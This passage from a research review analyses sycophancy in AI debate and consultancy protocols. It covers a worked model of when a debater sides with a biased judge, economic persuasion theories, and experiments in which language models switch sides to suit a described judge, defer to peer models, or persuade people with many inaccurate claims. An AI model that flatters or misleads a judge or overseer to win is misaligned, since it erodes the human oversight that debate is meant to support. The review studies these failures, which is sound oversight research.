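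In an open debate with the same judge and evidence as before, and no tailoring of the arguments, the protagonist wins 45% of the time if it opposes background checks and 55% if it defends them. So it chooses to defend them, whereas the lone adviser chose to oppose them.

A lone adviser that takes the weaker side has only the weaker argument to present, but nobody presents the stronger one against it, whereas in a debate the protagonist's opponent would. The protagonist therefore takes the unwelcome side once the evidence favours that side by 0.8, compared with 1.6 for the lone adviser.

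The protagonist still flatters the judge when the evidence is more evenly balanced. If the evidence favours the checks by only 0.5, the protagonist does better by opposing them, which wins 57% of the time. Argument-level tailoring can also move the threshold. If tailoring is worth 0.6 on the judge's side and 0.2 on the other, the evidence has to favour the other side by 1.2 before the protagonist will defend it.

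Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges. When the model chose the correct answer, the judges did slightly better in open consultancy than in open debate, but when it chose the wrong answer, they did much worse in consultancy. The model's choice did not depend on the judge, so this result indicates how much damage a wrong choice does, not how often flattery would cause one. It does support the idea that a lone adviser can lead a judge to a wrong answer more easily than a debater who faces an opponent can.

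Once the sides are settled, an open debate and a debate with assigned sides are the same contest in this model, with the same likely verdict. In an open debate, though, a protagonist wins more often by siding with the judge on close questions, so training on verdicts would reward choosing the judge's side. When sides are assigned, training can reinforce only tailoring arguments to the judge. The drawback is that one debater must argue for the worse answer every time.

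In the 2018 debate game, both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. Assume that each wins half the time when they agree, and that the judge is biased against background checks. If the evidence favours the checks by 0.5, a debater who defends them against an opponent who doesn't wins only 43% of the time, so both debaters oppose them. If the evidence favours the checks by 1.0, both defend them. Letting debaters agree spares them from having to defend a falsehood, but it can also leave nobody to challenge the judge's bias.

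Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, model employees who compete for rank by gathering information and making an investment decision. The competition itself can turn them into yes men whose decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. The employees are free to make any decision, so the result applies better to the 2018 game than to a debate with assigned sides.

In another possible protocol, one model answers the question, a critic looks for faults, and the judge then accepts or rejects the answer. The critic wins if the judge rejects it. The answerer can still choose its answer to please the judge, even though the protocol resembles a debate.

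How well the critic prevents this depends on how much of the opposing case it can present. A critic that presents all of it is equivalent to the opponent in an open debate, while one that presents none of it leaves the answerer in the same position as the lone adviser. If the critic presents half, the answerer will give the unwelcome answer only once the evidence favours it by about 1.07. When the evidence favours background checks by only 1.0, the judge accepts an answer against them 69% of the time and an answer in favour 67% of the time, so the answerer slightly prefers to flatter her.

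| Protocol | Who picks the side | Lead the evidence needs before the model argues against the judge | Its choice when the lead is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone adviser | The adviser | 1.6 | The judge's side |
| Answerer with a half-strength critic | The answerer | 1.07 | The judge's side |
| Open debate | The protagonist | 0.8 | The better-supported side |
| The 2018 debate game | Each debater | 0.8 | The better-supported side |
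| Assigned sides | The researchers | No choice | No choice |

These thresholds assume only two possible answers. An answerer may have many more, and could tell the judge that gun dealers should run checks but that friends and relatives should not have to. A vague or partial answer like this may please her while giving the critic little to attack. It might also be a sensible compromise, which is partly why the flattery would be hard to detect. Training the critic to do its task better could close some of the gap, and some of the training experiments test this.

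### When the judge can reject every option

The answerer's position also resembles that of the adviser in *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), because the judge can reject the answer outright. That adviser recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who can turn them all down. The two agree about which projects are better, but the adviser gets nothing if the decision-maker refuses them all.

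In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 and project two is worth either 4 or 6, with equal chances, and only the adviser knows the actual values. Suppose refusing both is worth 5.2 to the decision-maker. If the adviser always recommended the better project, a recommendation of project one would mean it was worth 7. A recommendation of project two would mean it was worth 5 on average, so she would refuse it, even though project two is better on average before any advice.

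The adviser responds by bending its recommendations toward project one. When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, it recommends project one a third of the time. Project two is then recommended less often when it is worth only 4, so its average value when recommended rises to exactly 5.2. The decision-maker accepts every recommendation of project one and a quarter of the recommendations of project two. She knows the adviser is pandering, and without the pandering she would never accept project two.

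Che and colleagues distinguish this pandering from Prendergast's theory, in which the worker tries to guess what the supervisor privately thinks. In their model, the adviser panders to what everybody knows about the projects, so hiding the judge's identity would not prevent it. A perfectly rational judge would not prevent it either. A debate in which the judge has to pick one of two answers does not create this incentive, because she cannot refuse both.

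The comparison is limited because Che and colleagues assume that the adviser also cares how good the chosen project is. Their analysis depends on the trade-off between project quality and getting a project accepted, which a model that gains only from acceptance doesn't face. The theory would better fit a model whose training also rewarded correct answers.

### Judges who weigh evidence and judges who like agreement

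The worked model doesn't explain why tailoring moves the judge. Economic theories of competing persuaders are more explicit about the audience, and their conclusions about competition differ largely because they assume different audiences.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models parties who try to influence a decision-maker with verifiable information. They can withhold facts, but she can check what they tell her. If she is sophisticated and knows both the subject and what the parties want, she may not need competition between them, because she can draw conclusions from what a party leaves out. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even eliminate her need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

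This is the most encouraging result for debate, because two debaters with assigned sides have almost completely opposed interests. If A leaves out that most felons avoid licensed dealers, B has a strong incentive to mention it. The judge does not have to suspect an omission, as long as she can check B's claim and weighs it properly.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, get an even stronger result from different assumptions. Their persuaders start with no private information. Each chooses what to investigate, at no cost, and the decision-maker sees all the results. A persuader can add to what she learns from the others but can't take any of it away. So if any persuader would benefit from her knowing more, that persuader will make sure she does.

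In a zero-sum contest, persuaders disclose fully as long as their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the judge's beliefs. For example, if the judge of a debate picks the side she finds more probable, the debater who is behind has nothing to lose from further evidence and will supply it. If instead each debater's chance of winning were proportional to the judge's confidence in its side, new evidence would on average neither help nor hurt either debater, so neither would have a reason to look for any.

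Both theories depend mostly on the assumption that the audience is rational. The decision-maker may begin with a strong opinion, but she revises it correctly when she sees the evidence, and pleasant wording alone has no effect on her. In the worked model's terms, tA and tB are zero. Neither theory shows that competition protects a judge who is susceptible to flattery. Both also cover only questions of fact, so they leave out the part of the verdict on background checks that depends on the judge's values.

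*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers hold beliefs that may be biased, and that they enjoy news that confirms those beliefs. Readers also dislike obvious slant, so a newspaper does best by reporting something between the data and the reader's belief. If the data imply 0, the reader believes 10, and she cares equally about confirmation and slant, the newspaper reports 5.

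When all readers share the same belief, two competing newspapers each slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, and they compete only by cutting their prices. Adding more papers does not change the slant. With rational readers, even a monopolist reports the data without slant, so in this theory accuracy depends on what readers want, and competition does not improve it.

When readers disagree with one another, a monopolist paper aims for the middle, but two competing papers move apart. In the main case, each slants toward a point 1.5 times as far from the middle as its most extreme readers. Papers that differ more can charge more, because readers are less willing to switch between them. The same behavior would be alarming in debaters, but they don't charge anything and so lack this incentive.

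Mullainathan and Shleifer also consider a conscientious reader who reads both newspapers. In their account, newspapers slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. If both slant the same way, she learns no more than she would from the less slanted one. If they slant in opposite directions, each prints what the other omits, so she gets all the facts.

A debate judge resembles both kinds of reader. She reads both sides, like the conscientious reader. But Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that the conscientious reader is too unimportant to affect what the papers print, whereas the judge is the only reader in a debate and both debaters write for her. If the debaters are free to choose their answers, the theory suggests that both will slant toward her, as papers do when all readers agree. By assigning them opposing sides, researchers create the opposition that a divided public creates in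 the news market, and the judge can compare the two accounts.

Of these theories, this one seems to fit a judge with political views best, though imperfectly. Unlike newspaper readers, a judge has instructions to reward the truth, so she may resist her taste for agreement. On points she can check, such as whether a quotation is accurate, she may behave much like the decision-maker in Milgrom and Roberts. In the model, the conscientious reader absorbs every fact that either paper prints, but Mullainathan and Shleifer cite research in which people found information less credible when it contradicted their beliefs. A judge who reacts that way could read both cases in full and still give too little weight to the one she disagrees with.

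Assigning sides may also fail to bring out facts the judge would resent. Suppose B has a statistic that supports background checks, but it comes from a gun-control group this judge despises. The statistic is worth 0.3 to B on its merits, but quoting the source would lose B 0.5 in goodwill. B leaves it out to avoid losing votes, and A has no reason to raise it because it helps B. Neither debater mentions the statistic, whereas in the newspaper theory one side always prints what the other omits.

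## Experiments that look for sycophancy inside debates

In the worked model, a debater who can choose its side takes the judge's side unless the evidence clearly favours the other one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most direct test to date of whether language models do the same. The researchers established which side of a question a model favoured, described a judge who would probably favour the other side, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend.

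### Choosing a side for a hostile judge

The researchers collected 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas with two possible actions, and 50 were moral scenarios from cognitive science papers. The other 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one dilemma, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her creation for mass destruction, and must decide whether to keep working on it.

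The experiment used four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, in at most 50 words and with instructions to take a clear stance. The researchers treated its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped a question for all four models if any of them changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

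The models answered very consistently. The researchers asked each question six times and measured how much a model's answers varied using entropy, on a scale that runs from 0 to about 1.10. The models' averages were between 0.011 and 0.021. One deviating answer in six gives a question a score of 0.45, so each model must have answered nearly every question the same way all six times.

A model can answer a question consistently without holding a firm belief about it, though. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that on questions where people disagree, models can give nuanced assessments in open-ended answers but tend to take a side when they act as judges or debaters. Carro and colleagues' prompt did not allow a nuanced answer, so some of the beliefs they measured may only be the option a model reliably picks when it has to pick one. Their filter also removed the questions that models answered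 inconsistently, which may be the ones where a judge's views would influence them most.

For the remaining questions, the researchers wrote judge personas that conflicted with the models' beliefs. For example, one model had put professional duty above retribution, so they described the judge as vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. This is an identity cue, but a model can easily infer the verdict from it.

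The prompt told the model that it was an expert debater whose goal was to convince the judge of its chosen stance "to win the game". It then asked which stance the model would defend in front of this judge. The comparison prompt was almost identical but did not describe the judge. The researchers also ran both versions for consultancy.

All four models abandoned their earlier stance much more often when the prompt described a hostile judge, and rarely did so without that description. McNemar's test, which compares paired answers to the same questions and counts only the pairs that differ, gave a p-value below 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

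The p-value doesn't measure how often the models switched, and Carro and colleagues give the rates in a chart but not in the text. The test would produce a p-value that low if the persona made a model switch on just 20 of the 145 questions and never had the opposite effect. The paper's summary that models "tend to prefer" the stance aligned with the judge suggests a much higher rate, but the test doesn't establish that any model switched on most questions.

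Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants than as debaters, which fits the worked model's prediction about lone advisers. The two GPT models switched more often as debaters, which was closer to what Carro and colleagues had expected. So debating did not reliably make models less willing to take the judge's side, and it seems to have made the two GPT models more willing.

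This comparison is limited evidence about the effect of opponents. When the models chose their sides, no opponent had spoken, and the debate prompt did not mention that one would. It called the model "an expert debater" in a debate, while the consultancy prompt called it "an expert consultant" in a consultancy game. The models had to infer from the word "debate" that somebody would attack their case. The McNemar tests compared the prompts with and without a persona, so they don't show whether the difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant.

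### Winning with a sincere case

The models then argued their cases before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time, for three turns of about 200 words each, and every pair of models argued both sides of every question. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. They treated each model as two players, one defending its prior belief and one arguing against it.

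Every model had a higher rating when it defended its own belief. The same pattern appeared in consultancy, whether the consultant chose its side or the researchers assigned it. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The pattern also suggests that a model may argue less persuasively when it gives up its own position to suit the judge, so for switching to help, the judge's lean would have to be strong enough to make up for that.

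But the judge may have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. Across the simultaneous debates on a question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, although the debaters kept changing. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own prior beliefs played a substantial part. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prior beliefs also influenced models that rated persuasive arguments. A bare assertion that matched what a model had learned in training could score higher than a well-made argument against it, even when the researchers told the model to judge only the rhetoric. They found the same problem when models judged debates.

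The questions make this explanation more plausible. One is whether a judge should accept a large bribe to let a defendant go. The debaters' preferred answer was to refuse, which is also easier to defend and probably what another commercial assistant would favour. Having both models argue both sides prevents either from gaining an unfair advantage, but it cannot distinguish a sincere case from an easy one if all the models hold the same belief. If the debate judge also held that belief, these debates show how much a debater gains by arguing for the judge's view, which is the incentive to choose that side.

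In a further test, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a single model had written about the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also judged those arguments slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less aggressive of the pair only 46% of the time.

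Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, who find lying mentally demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie. They doubt how far the analogy extends to models. A simpler possibility is that a debater with the harder side needs more evidence. The bias that Zahraei and colleagues describe cannot easily explain these ratings, because if GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' beliefs, it should have preferred the arguments that agreed with those beliefs.

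The two results are compatible because Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which stance was right after reading a whole exchange, while GPT-5-chat rated single arguments for particular qualities. Together they suggest that a model that adopts a side to please the judge can write better-looking arguments for that side and still lose the debate.

### Sycophancy or obedience

The main objection to calling these switches sycophantic is that the models were following instructions. The prompt set the goal of winning and described the judge, so a model that picks the side the judge favours may only be doing its task well. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a tension between staying faithful to a belief and carrying out the persuasion task.

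The comparison condition also told the models to win, but gave them no usable information about the judge. The experiment therefore shows that models use a description of the judge when told to win, but it can't show whether they would do so without that instruction.

Sycophancy is hard to separate from obedience in chat too, even though users rarely tell a model to win their approval. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, on one group of topics, a model agreed with the stance in the prompt 93% of the time when the prompt sounded like a casual friend, compared with 5% for neutral wording and 2% for an expert framing. The friendly wording apparently signaled that agreement was welcome. If a change of tone can have that effect, an explicit instruction to persuade a vindictive judge could easily cause a model that is otherwise not very sycophantic to switch sides.

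*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticises sycophancy studies in general for treating any departure from a model's initial answer as capitulation. Carro and colleagues' measure is open to this criticism because it counts every change of side the same way. A description of a vindictive judge brings up retribution, and a model might then give it more weight without trying to please anyone.

The experiment also had no judge who agreed with the model, and no description that was irrelevant to the question. Without those controls, we can't rule out that any description of a judge makes a model's choice less stable. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that details such as a user's age and education had little effect on answers in chat. But it would have been easy to check by giving the models an irrelevant detail about the judge, such as a hobby.

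It may not matter to someone running an open debate whether sycophancy or obedience causes the switching. Debaters always aim to win, and in both cases the judge hears a protagonist that chose its side to suit her.

How well sycophancy in chat predicts a model's behavior in debates depends on why debaters switch to the judge's side. If they switch because they are told to win, sycophancy toward users is a poor predictor, since a model trained never to flatter users would still switch when given that instruction. If they switch out of a habit carried over from chat, reducing sycophancy there should also make debaters more independent.

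Researchers could separate the explanations by describing the same vindictive judge but telling the model to defend whichever side it considers right. An obedient model should then keep its original position, while a sycophantic one should still move toward the judge. Researchers could also test many models in both chat and debate to see whether the most sycophantic chat assistants switch sides most often as debaters. Carro and colleagues did not measure sycophancy in chat, and their four models would have been too few for a useful comparison. Fu and colleagues' role-play experiment offers some indirect support for a habit, because models moved toward their users about as far when playing an assigned character as without one, but nobody had told those models to win.

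The side a model chooses also doesn't show whether the choice helps it win. The debaters had read about a vindictive judge, but Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates with no persona and with instructions to be analytical and objective. The nearest evidence comes from consultancy, where models that chose a side against their own belief won less often than models that chose the side they believed in. Switching may have lost them votes with the real judge even if it might have won votes from the judge they had read about.

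That gap matters for predictions about training. Training rewards whatever wins before the actual judge, so models could learn to ignore descriptions that turn out to be wrong or irrelevant. If the description is accurate, training could strengthen the switching. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice of stance affects win rates.

Their debates with alternating turns would be poorly suited to answering the question. The debater who chose a side spoke first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. That debater's results would therefore mix the effect of choosing a side with the disadvantage of speaking first.

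The experiment also doesn't measure whether the debaters tailored the arguments themselves. The prompts for the opening arguments described the judge again, so the debaters had the information and motive to adapt their reasons and tone. But the researchers ran full debates only with a persona. Without one, they stopped after the model chose its side, so there are no arguments to compare with those written for the hostile judge. A comparison like the résumé experiment, with the debater's side fixed and only the judge's description changed, would measure this.

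### Open debate before judge personas

Kenton and colleagues had already let debaters argue for their own answers in 2024, but to test whether debate amplifies the mistakes a model already makes. If the model's own answer is wrong, it might still convince a weaker judge, and training on that judge's verdicts would then reinforce the error.

Kenton and colleagues used copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as debaters and models of equal or lesser ability as judges. Gemini chose to defend the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions with images. On all three types of task, judges accepted Gemini's chosen answer at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions Gemini got wrong were harder than average, which could partly explain why judges did poorly on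 them in open consultancy.

Carro and colleagues point out that the earlier prompts gave no purpose for the choice and so did not inform the model that its answer would become a position in a debate. A full test of side choice would combine the two designs and have the judge described in the prompt decide the debate.

Later studies also examine when debate helps a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes its own answer and another criticises it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improves on consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of capability. Their evidence comes from code, logic and mathematics, where a debater can make little use of a judge's political identity.

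### Giving way to the opponent

AI researchers also use "debate" for a cooperative method, usually called multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Nobody assigns them sides, and the aim is a better joint answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studies sycophancy in this setting and defines it as excessive agreement with another model at the expense of the task.

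Yao and colleagues had groups of two or three models debate multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU Pro, which covers academic knowledge, and CommonsenseQA. The models were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, or a mixture of the two. The researchers counted how often a group failed to settle on the right answer when its models had disagreed at first and at least one had been right. They call this failure disagreement collapse. In some runs, another copy of Qwen3-32B acted as judge and made the final decision.

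| Pair of debaters | MMLU Pro, no judge | MMLU Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 62.7% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama and Llama | 62.1% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen and Llama | 55.3% | 41.6% | 80.4% | 35.5% |

A judge appears to help considerably, but the way failures are counted favors the groups that had one. Without a judge, two models that still disagree at the end count as a failure, even if one of them had the right answer throughout. A judge has to decide, and choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer would fail only half the time. The failure rates with a judge, 36% to 46%, are only somewhat better than that. Most groups of three debaters had a higher collapse rate with a judge than without one, although their overall accuracy was still slightly higher in nearly every case.

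To test whether sycophancy caused these failures, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score how far each model echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Models with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 on CommonsenseQA. For judges, the correlation between echoing the debaters and deciding wrongly was 0.64.

The correlation of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for models that changed their responses to match others, and a model that abandons a correct answer in a disagreement has often done that. The debaters were also prompted to use the other models' solutions "as additional advice", which encourages them to reconsider. The obedience objection therefore applies here too, except that these instructions encourage agreement with another debater.

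Some of the deference probably goes beyond weighing the arguments. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that models in such discussions update their answers differently depending on whether a response is their own or a peer's. If they updated only on the reasoning, it would not matter who wrote the response.

Yao and colleagues also gave the debaters personas on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. When a Qwen model debated a Llama model on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest when both were troublemakers. In debates between two Qwen models, accuracy was lowest when both were peacemakers. The effects were fairly small, and the judge's persona made little difference.

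These experiments show that models can be too agreeable with one another, but not that debaters will flatter a judge. In competitive debate, training on verdicts should discourage agreeing with an opponent but could encourage flattering the judge. For example, if the model defending background checks accepts its opponent's claim that the checks never stop criminals, it damages its own case. If it praises the conservative judge's respect for responsible gun owners, it keeps its position and may gain her vote.

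*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it can answer correctly, is a separate behaviour from sycophantic praise of the user. A model's collapse rate in cooperative discussions is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave towards a judge.

Yao and colleagues' results are more useful as evidence about the opponent. Exposure can deter tailoring only if the opponent objects, and an opponent that gives way to confident claims will be bad at objecting. If A tells the conservative judge that felons never buy from private sellers, and B accepts the claim because A sounds sure, A pleases the judge with a falsehood without penalty.

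Competitive instructions should reduce this problem. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning and forbade them to concede, whereas Yao and colleagues asked theirs to treat other answers as advice. Telling debaters to win encourages a protagonist to choose the judge's side, but it also gives the opponent a reason to attack.

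## Persuasion experiments on tailored and competing messages

An opponent's objections matter only if tailoring works on the judge. Most of the evidence on whether it works on people comes from experiments in which a model tries to change one person's mind and the researchers vary the information it has about that person. They call the tailoring personalisation, or microtargeting when the message is political.

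### GPT-4 against people it knew something about

The experiment closest to a debate is by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people, who stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Each participant spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's details, and GPT-4 was prompted to use them to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

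The researchers ran 150 debates for each of the four combinations. They used debates between two people without personal details as the baseline and estimated how much each other combination changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate than before.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
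| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| A person with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% overstates the effect of tailoring, because it compares a model that had the details with people who did not. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates that effect. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. After finding a calculation error, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, revised the p-value to 0.07. The details raised the odds of higher agreement by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If half of GPT-4's opponents would have ended above some level of agreement when it lacked the details, about 60% would have done so when it had them. The interval for that share runs from 49% to 69%, so the experiment is compatible with no effect and with a very large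 one.

GPT-4's arguments also looked much the same on measures such as length, emotional tone and analytical language whether or not it had the details. If the details helped, they probably changed which arguments GPT-4 picked, and these measures would not detect that.

Unlike debate judges, the participants argued a side themselves. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had their personal details, they tended to finish more convinced of the side they had defended. A judge has no side to defend, so she may be easier to persuade, and the size of the effect on her could be quite different.

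### Smaller effects in larger experiments

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already tested political tailoring on a much larger sample of 8,587 participants in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their web application put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 wrote each person a message on one of four political issues. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, GPT-4 used up to nine attributes, and the tailored messages were on average no more effective than a well-written generic one.

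*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed three other early experiments on political attitudes, none of which found a significant difference between the effects of targeted and untargeted messages. The University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of Hackenburg and Margetts' result suggested as a possible explanation that even leading models could not always reproduce the spread of opinion within narrow demographic groups. A model that misjudges what people like the judge believe will tailor its message to views the judge may not hold.

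These experiments used single messages, and a conversation gives a model more chances to adapt. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raises the possibility that personalisation would help more over several turns. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation in conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group.

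They tried three ways of personalising. The first added the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it to the model's prompt. The second trained models on past conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political details. The third used the same information to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive a response will be, and used its predictions to choose which response to send. Averaged over the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in attitude (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth as much.

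The same experiments also compared styles of argument. One was moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's moral values. For example, a debater might defend background checks to a conservative judge by talking about a sheriff and law-abiding owners. Models told to use moral reframing persuaded people less than models given only the basic instruction. This result counts against the assumption that appealing to a judge's values wins votes, but it is an imperfect test of tailoring because a model without personalisation had to learn the listener's values from the conversation and could get them wrong.

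### Why the estimates differ

The amount of information about the person does not explain the gap between these results. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six attributes of each person and obtained a large, imprecise estimate. The 2025 experiments obtained a small estimate, even though they gave some models the person's own opinion and reasons, which is far more information than a debater would normally have about a judge.

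The kind of information might matter more. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than the others. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) that preceded their article, describes a similar experiment by Simchon and colleagues, in which political advertisements rewritten to suit people's personality traits were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. A judge persona that describes temperament could therefore be more useful to a debater than one that describes age and party, although Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' results on chat suggest that models respond mostly to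 ideology.

Personalisation also has more room to help when the generic argument is weak. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and without personal details it was not clearly more persuasive than a person. Models in the 2025 experiments could write at length and were already moving people by eight to ten points. Debaters that already argue well may therefore gain relatively little from knowing the judge.

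Part of the difference comes from how the studies report their outcomes. The 48.7% figure is an increase in the odds of crossing a level of agreement, while the 0.43 points are an average movement along a scale. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal details moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than human opponents did, or about 9% of the scale. That gap includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the details.

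The remaining difference could be chance. With 150 debates in each group, Salvi and colleagues could reliably detect only a large effect, while the 2025 estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect much above half a point for the average conversation. I would therefore give the 2025 estimate more weight. Tailoring a conversation to a person probably helps a little on average, and may help more in settings that the large experiments did not cover.

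An advantage that small would be hard to pick up in training. In the worked model of the verdict, tailoring raised a debater's chance of winning by ten percentage points. With a cut-off of two standard errors, about 200 debates with tailoring and 200 without would be enough to distinguish that difference from chance. A difference of 0.43 percentage points would take about 108,000 of each. Training doesn't involve a test of this kind, and a long enough run could still accumulate small advantages, but habits that win more votes would be reinforced sooner and more strongly.

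This argument applies to human judges, but developers may use models instead. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment on pro-environmental behaviour in which simulated users responded strongly to personalised chatbots, but these chatbots changed real participants' behaviour no more than ordinary chatbots did. A debater trained with simulated conservatives as judges could learn to tailor its arguments because the simulation rewards tailoring, even if real conservatives would not reward it.

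### What moves people more than tailoring

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive style was supplying facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, 2.29 more than the basic instruction when averaged across the studies. Styles that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.30 more points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

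One of those methods resembles training on verdicts. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief, had a persuader generate at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of the open models and an average of 0.63 points to that of the commercial ones. The selected replies from the open models contained 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so selection must also have favoured something else. Flattery is possible, but tailoring to the individual is unlikely because personalisation had a small effect in the same experiments.

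*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, the partner argued for one of ten UK policy positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses.

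The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about a non-political topic, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models were prompted to persuade by providing information, so the experiments do not show what tailoring would have added. Some indirect evidence comes from the human persuaders, who reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have chosen the one that suited the person they were talking to.

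The models' advantage seems to come from how much they said. They averaged 294 words per reply and almost 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human debater, they made about 12 claims, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's impression that the partner had lied or made things up.

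If this carries over to judges, training on their verdicts would teach debaters to pack in claims, true or false, well before it taught them to flatter. Debaters would still be exploiting judges, but through a weakness that conservatives and progressives share, so hiding the judge's identity would not prevent it. Unlike these conversations, a debate restrains this strategy by giving both sides the same word limit and letting an opponent challenge false claims. Equal word limits could also make tailoring relatively more valuable, because neither debater can win by saying more. Salvi and colleagues' results with GPT-4, which had to be brief, are consistent with this, but the evidence is limited.

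In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who began by opposing the position supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. A lone adviser who wants only to win should still take the person's side if more than 48% of those who already agree would continue to agree, which seems very likely. Choosing the judge's side could therefore give a large advantage even if tailoring the arguments gives a small one.

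### Two opposing messages

In all of these experiments, one persuader tried to sway one person, and no one else argued the other side. Political scientists have studied what happens when people hear both sides, mostly through framing experiments. A frame stresses one consideration in an issue over the others. For example, a speaker can frame background checks as a matter of crime or of liberty.

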